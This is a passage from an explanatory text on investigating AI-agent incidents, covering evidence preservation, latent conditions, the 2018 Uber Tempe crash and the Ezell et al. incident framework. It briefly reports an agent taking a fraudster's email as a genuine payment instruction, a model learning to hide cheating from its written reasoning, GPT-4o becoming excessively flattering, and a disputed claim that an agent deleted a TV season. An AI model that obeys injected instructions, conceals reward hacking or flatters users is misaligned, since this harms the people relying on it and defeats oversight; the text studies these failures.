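Strict liability gives a company a reason to prevent losses, but it doesn't determine how the company prevents them. One company might spend €15,700 a year on phone calls, while another might keep the one-click screen and threaten to dismiss any approver who lets a fraud through.

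## Investigating after an incident

When an agent has sent €40,000 to a fraudster, an investigator will probably find the approver's click first, because it has a name and a time attached. The decisions that made a careless click likely came earlier, and perhaps nobody wrote them down. A company that starts by asking who is to blame will tend to blame the approver before anyone has looked for those decisions.

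### Five steps, with blame last

A fixed order of work makes this less likely:

1. Preserve the logs, credentials, model version and instructions.
2. Build a timeline.
3. Establish what each person could see and do at the time.
4. Look for earlier decisions that made the error likely.
5. Only then consider whether anyone deserves blame.

IT should stop the agent at once and revoke any credential a thief could still use. Before revoking other credentials, rewriting the agent's instructions or changing anything else, it should save the instructions and the agent's stored notes, list what each credential allowed, and record the exact model version. Nian and colleagues surveyed existing approaches to recording what agents do and found only two with any protection against tampering. An investigator should therefore assume that someone could still alter the log, and copy it on the first day.

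Other companies hold part of the evidence. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) explains that a deployer's logs may be better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour, while a tool provider's logs may show more about the tool's effects. The company should ask the vendor and the bank in writing to keep their records.

The timeline should begin with the decision to use the agent, not with the fraudster's email. It should also include things that failed to happen, such as an alert the software should have sent. Each entry needs a label showing whether it comes from a record, a witness or a guess, so that nobody later mistakes a guess for a fact.

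In the third step, the investigator reconstructs the approver's screen and queue and, before showing her the log, asks what she thought was happening. The investigator should ask the manager and the vendor's engineers the same questions. In the fourth step, the investigator finds out who could have supplied any information the approver lacked, such as the old account number.

### Errors and the conditions behind them

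Accident investigators have long separated these two kinds of cause, which the British psychologist James Reason called active errors and latent conditions. People in direct contact with a system make active errors, which usually have an immediate effect. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers or regulators, and may do no harm for years. The approver's click is an active error, while the uninformative screen and the quota of 300 payments a day are latent conditions that will remain for her replacement if the company dismisses her.

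Every workplace has latent conditions, even those where nothing goes wrong, so an investigator who looks for them will always find some. Reason himself asked in a 1999 essay whether investigators had begun to search too widely. To limit the search, a critic should have to name a specific measure that was possible at the time, as the majority required in *Bemba*.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened, distorts the search in the other direction. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those he told the outcome rated it as more likely than others did, and they could not set that knowledge aside when he asked them to. An investigator who knows about the fraud will likewise find the new account number obvious, even though it was one line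 among hundreds for the approver.

The substitution test is a partial remedy. Investigators ask whether another person with similar training and motivation could have made the same error in the same circumstances. If so, blaming the person who made it makes little sense. A company can run the test by adding a copy of the fraudulent payment to the practice queues of five other approvers, without telling them which item it is.

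Five people are too few to establish that anyone was at fault, though. If ordinary approvers miss such a payment 30% of the time, all five will still catch it in about 17% of tests (0.7⁵). The test can also make a whole team's bad habits look acceptable. If nobody on the team phones suppliers any more, the investigator should ask what the manager knew about it.

### Inquiries that leave blame to others

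People who expect punishment have a reason to say less, and international aviation rules are meant to remove that reason. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, maintained by the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an accident investigation. The investigation is not meant to assign blame or liability, and must be separate from any proceedings that do. The annex also restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings.

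In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) similarly investigates serious transport accidents without assigning fault. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains that no part of the Board's report on an accident may be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages arising from that accident. The ban applies to civil claims but not to prosecutions, and lawyers can generally still use the factual reports of the NTSB's investigators, which leave out the Board's conclusions about cause.

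The Board must still name a "probable cause", which readers easily mistake for a verdict. That report describes a crash in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. The crash is a good case for comparing such an inquiry with the legal proceedings that followed.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo driven by Uber's software hit her at 39 miles an hour and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel.

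The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds earlier, about 350 feet away. The NTSB used the car's own data to reconstruct what followed:

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Saw no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle, then by turns an unknown object and a vehicle | Predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
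| 2.6 | A bicycle | Made the same two predictions |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for a second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The software never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, which showed that she was crossing. Its design also didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

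Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked afterward. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

### What Uber had decided beforehand

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The car's standard system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

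Uber's software could also brake, but within limits. After detecting an emergency, it waited one second in case of a false alarm, without alerting the driver. It could use only about three-quarters of the braking force that police found the car could produce. It would brake that hard only if doing so could prevent a collision, not just reduce its severity. By the time it detected the danger to Herzberg, it could no longer prevent the collision within those limits, so the design left Vasquez to respond.

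Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection. The second person might have spotted a hazard, and their presence also reminded the driver to pay attention.

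Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. On the night of the crash, she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds. She had completed the same route 73 times, and people watch an automated system less closely when it rarely fails.

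When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and added a camera that alerted drivers who looked away. It had also moved its own radars to another frequency, which resolved the technical conflict with Volvo's braking system and let Uber keep that system on.

### Who answered for the crash

| Process | Whom it held responsible | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
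| NTSB inquiry | Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause; Uber, Herzberg and the state of Arizona as contributors | Sensor data, video, phone records, interviews, company policies, simulations |
| Prosecutors' review of Uber | Not Uber | "All the evidence presented", with no published reasons |
| Criminal case against the driver | Vasquez | A guilty plea, without a trial |
| The family's claim | No finding, because Uber settled | No court weighed any |

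The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and a failure to plan for their inattention, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it sent the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. On 4 March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and returned the case. The office did not explain its decision further (Jones Day, 2019), and it referred the driver's conduct to the police for more investigation (Insurance Journal, *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash*, 2019). The decision came eight months before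 the NTSB adopted its findings about Uber, though federal investigators had disclosed soon after the crash that the automatic braking was off. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family by the time of the decision (Fortune, 2019).

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) quotes the prosecutor saying that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer answered that a crash was only a matter of time because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee.

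Because the driver pleaded guilty, no trial tested what she had been looking at. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her, because her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber's employees on a work phone. She had told the NTSB that she was using the tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this. The camera recorded where her eyes went but not the phone. Her eyes were off the road in every version, but Uber would bear more of the blame if she was reading work messages.

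Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, since she had time to act and knew about the phone ban. But Uber's managers also had control over the brakes, the staffing and the supervision, and the 18 earlier violations gave them evidence of a pattern, not just a general risk. Those violations came from occasional checks, so the true number was probably higher. This matters for the substitution test because it suggests that a comparable driver might well have looked away too. That doesn't excuse a deliberate breach of the rule, but it makes it hard to treat Vasquez as the only problem.

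A criminal charge requires much stronger proof than a safety finding, so a decision not to prosecute is not a finding of innocence. Still, only the person nearest the crash was punished.

### Does a blame-free inquiry protect the company?

Critics of blame-free investigation argue that it suits organisations. "The system failed" can be a polite way to avoid saying that an executive ignored a warning. The victim's family can't put the official conclusions before a jury, and the company under investigation often helps with the inquiry. Uber and Volvo, for example, were formal parties to the NTSB's investigation.

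Supporters reply with the idea of a "just culture", which Reason helped to popularise. For example, a 2014 EU regulation on reporting aviation incidents protects people from punishment for actions that match their training and experience, but adds that "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated". This standard would protect an approver who misread a confusing screen, but not one who logged a phone call she never made, or a manager who knew that approvers were skipping the calls and hid it.

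A manager who decides whether an action was a "wilful violation" or a "system failure" will tend to call the staff's actions violations and their own actions system failures. A company can reduce this bias by giving the decision to somebody outside the manager's line of command and applying the same test to everyone in the timeline.

The NTSB's inquiry into the Tempe crash assigned no blame, yet it documented Uber's failures in far more detail than the prosecution did. This is evidence against the claim that such inquiries shield companies from scrutiny. They may still shield companies from consequences, since the NTSB can only recommend changes. The sensible conclusion is that a company needs both a safety inquiry and a process for assigning blame, in that order.

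### What investigators of agents need

The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber gave it comprehensive data. No public body with comparable powers appears to investigate AI agents used in ordinary business, so most inquiries depend on what the companies choose to share.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what such an inquiry should look for. They adapt methods from aviation and other dangerous industries, and sort causes into three groups:

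- **System factors** are choices in training and design, including the developer's standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** are the task, the tools and the information the agent had in a particular case.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures by the agent to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

Cognitive errors are the immediate cause of the harm, but the other factors produce them, much as latent conditions lead to active errors. In the invoice case, the agent made a cognitive error when it took a fraudster's email for a genuine instruction. The email was a contextual factor, and software that failed to screen incoming messages was a system factor. Each of the three calls for a different remedy, and often a different company is responsible.

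Investigators need three kinds of information to test such explanations. The last column below shows what an outsider, such as an unpaid supplier or a journalist, can usually get today without a court order or the company's help.

| Information | Examples | What outsiders can usually get |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The user's instructions, pages visited, the model's written reasoning | Their own messages to and from the agent |
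| System documentation and access | Training methods, standing instructions, the connecting code | Published descriptions and any open-source code |
| Information about tools | What each tool does, its permissions and known faults | Public manuals, but not the permissions this agent had |

Public incident databases don't fill these gaps. Reporting to them is voluntary, so they usually leave out sensitive material such as the model's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep this information and give it to investigators on request, but the recommendation isn't binding.

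Finding the cause of an incident can require the developer's inside knowledge, and even that may not be enough. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising a political topic in unrelated conversations. Anyone could see its answers, but only a statement from xAI established that a change to its standing instructions was the cause. A month earlier, an OpenAI update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had full access but could only suggest that several changes, each apparently beneficial, might together have caused the problem.

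Even the model's written reasoning may be misleading. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised a model for writing about cheating, and the model learned to hide the cheating instead. An investigator should therefore ask the developer whether it rewarded or penalised the model during training for what it wrote in its reasoning.

The framework's contextual factors describe the agent's surroundings, but they have no obvious place for facts that matter when deciding whom to blame, such as the approver's quota or a manager who ignored complaints. The aviation system that Ezell and colleagues take as a model has separate levels for supervision and for the organisation, and an investigator of a company's agent should add both.

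### The television season that an agent may not have deleted

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted an entire season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* about five weeks before its premiere. Its unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the finished episodes. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reports that the broadcaster TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but did not know of any AI involvement.

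TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no AI agent had "acted independently" and blamed the "human factor". Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, pointed out that this did not rule AI out. If a person had told an agent to clear some space on the server, both of Lindqvist's statements could still be true. The next day Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, reported that an agent had deleted the season, under a subheading that attributed the loss to human error and a failed backup.

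By 19 October, TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). This is the best available account, and it may well be right. But TV4 is not a neutral party, and neither Landymore nor Priestley quotes Mastiff, whose server it was. The coverage contains no log, no name for the supposed agent and no description of what the person did wrong.

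The reports agree that the edited episodes were gone, the raw footage survived and the premiere moved to 2027. TV4 also said that the backup had failed, which may be the most useful fact for an investigator, because a working backup would have made the deletion a minor nuisance whoever or whatever caused it. But the public argument was about whether to blame a machine or a person, and nobody in these reports asked who was responsible for checking the backup.

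An explanation of "human error" should prompt further inquiry. Amazon used a similar phrase for the Kiro outage, and the Post Office was confident for years that sub-postmasters were to blame for its shortfalls. The Swedish case is poor evidence against either the agent or any employee, so it shouldn't count in statistics as an agent's failure until someone publishes better evidence.

### Using complaints as clues

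Disputes like this can still help an investigator. In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, an opinion article in *PNAS*, Killoran and Park (2026) argue that companies should treat public blame of AI as a sign of where something went wrong, rather than dismiss it as scapegoating. They still accept that software can't be morally responsible, and they warn that institutions hide behind phrases such as "the algorithm made the decision".

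Complaints can be sorted into three kinds. "I don't know how it works" suggests that the system is too opaque. "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that the design took authority away from people who needed it. "It should never allow that to happen" suggests that the outcome broke a moral or safety norm, so a technical repair may not be enough.

In a 2023 lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth, families of patients who had died allege that its nH Predict software wrongly denied care the patients' doctors had approved. They say UnitedHealth knew nine in ten of the software's decisions were wrong and counted on fewer than one in a hundred patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the software was only a guide and human reviewers made every decision. As with any approval gate, an investigator could test that defence by looking at what happened when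 reviewers went against the software's advice.

The article reports no new experiment, and its categories are only a starting point. A complaint is evidence of how the system looked to the person complaining, who may be wrong about the cause, as *Aftonbladet*'s sources may have been. The method probably works better inside a company, where an investigator can check complaints against the records. If several approvers say they can't refuse a payment, the company can test the refuse button right away, before any money goes missing.
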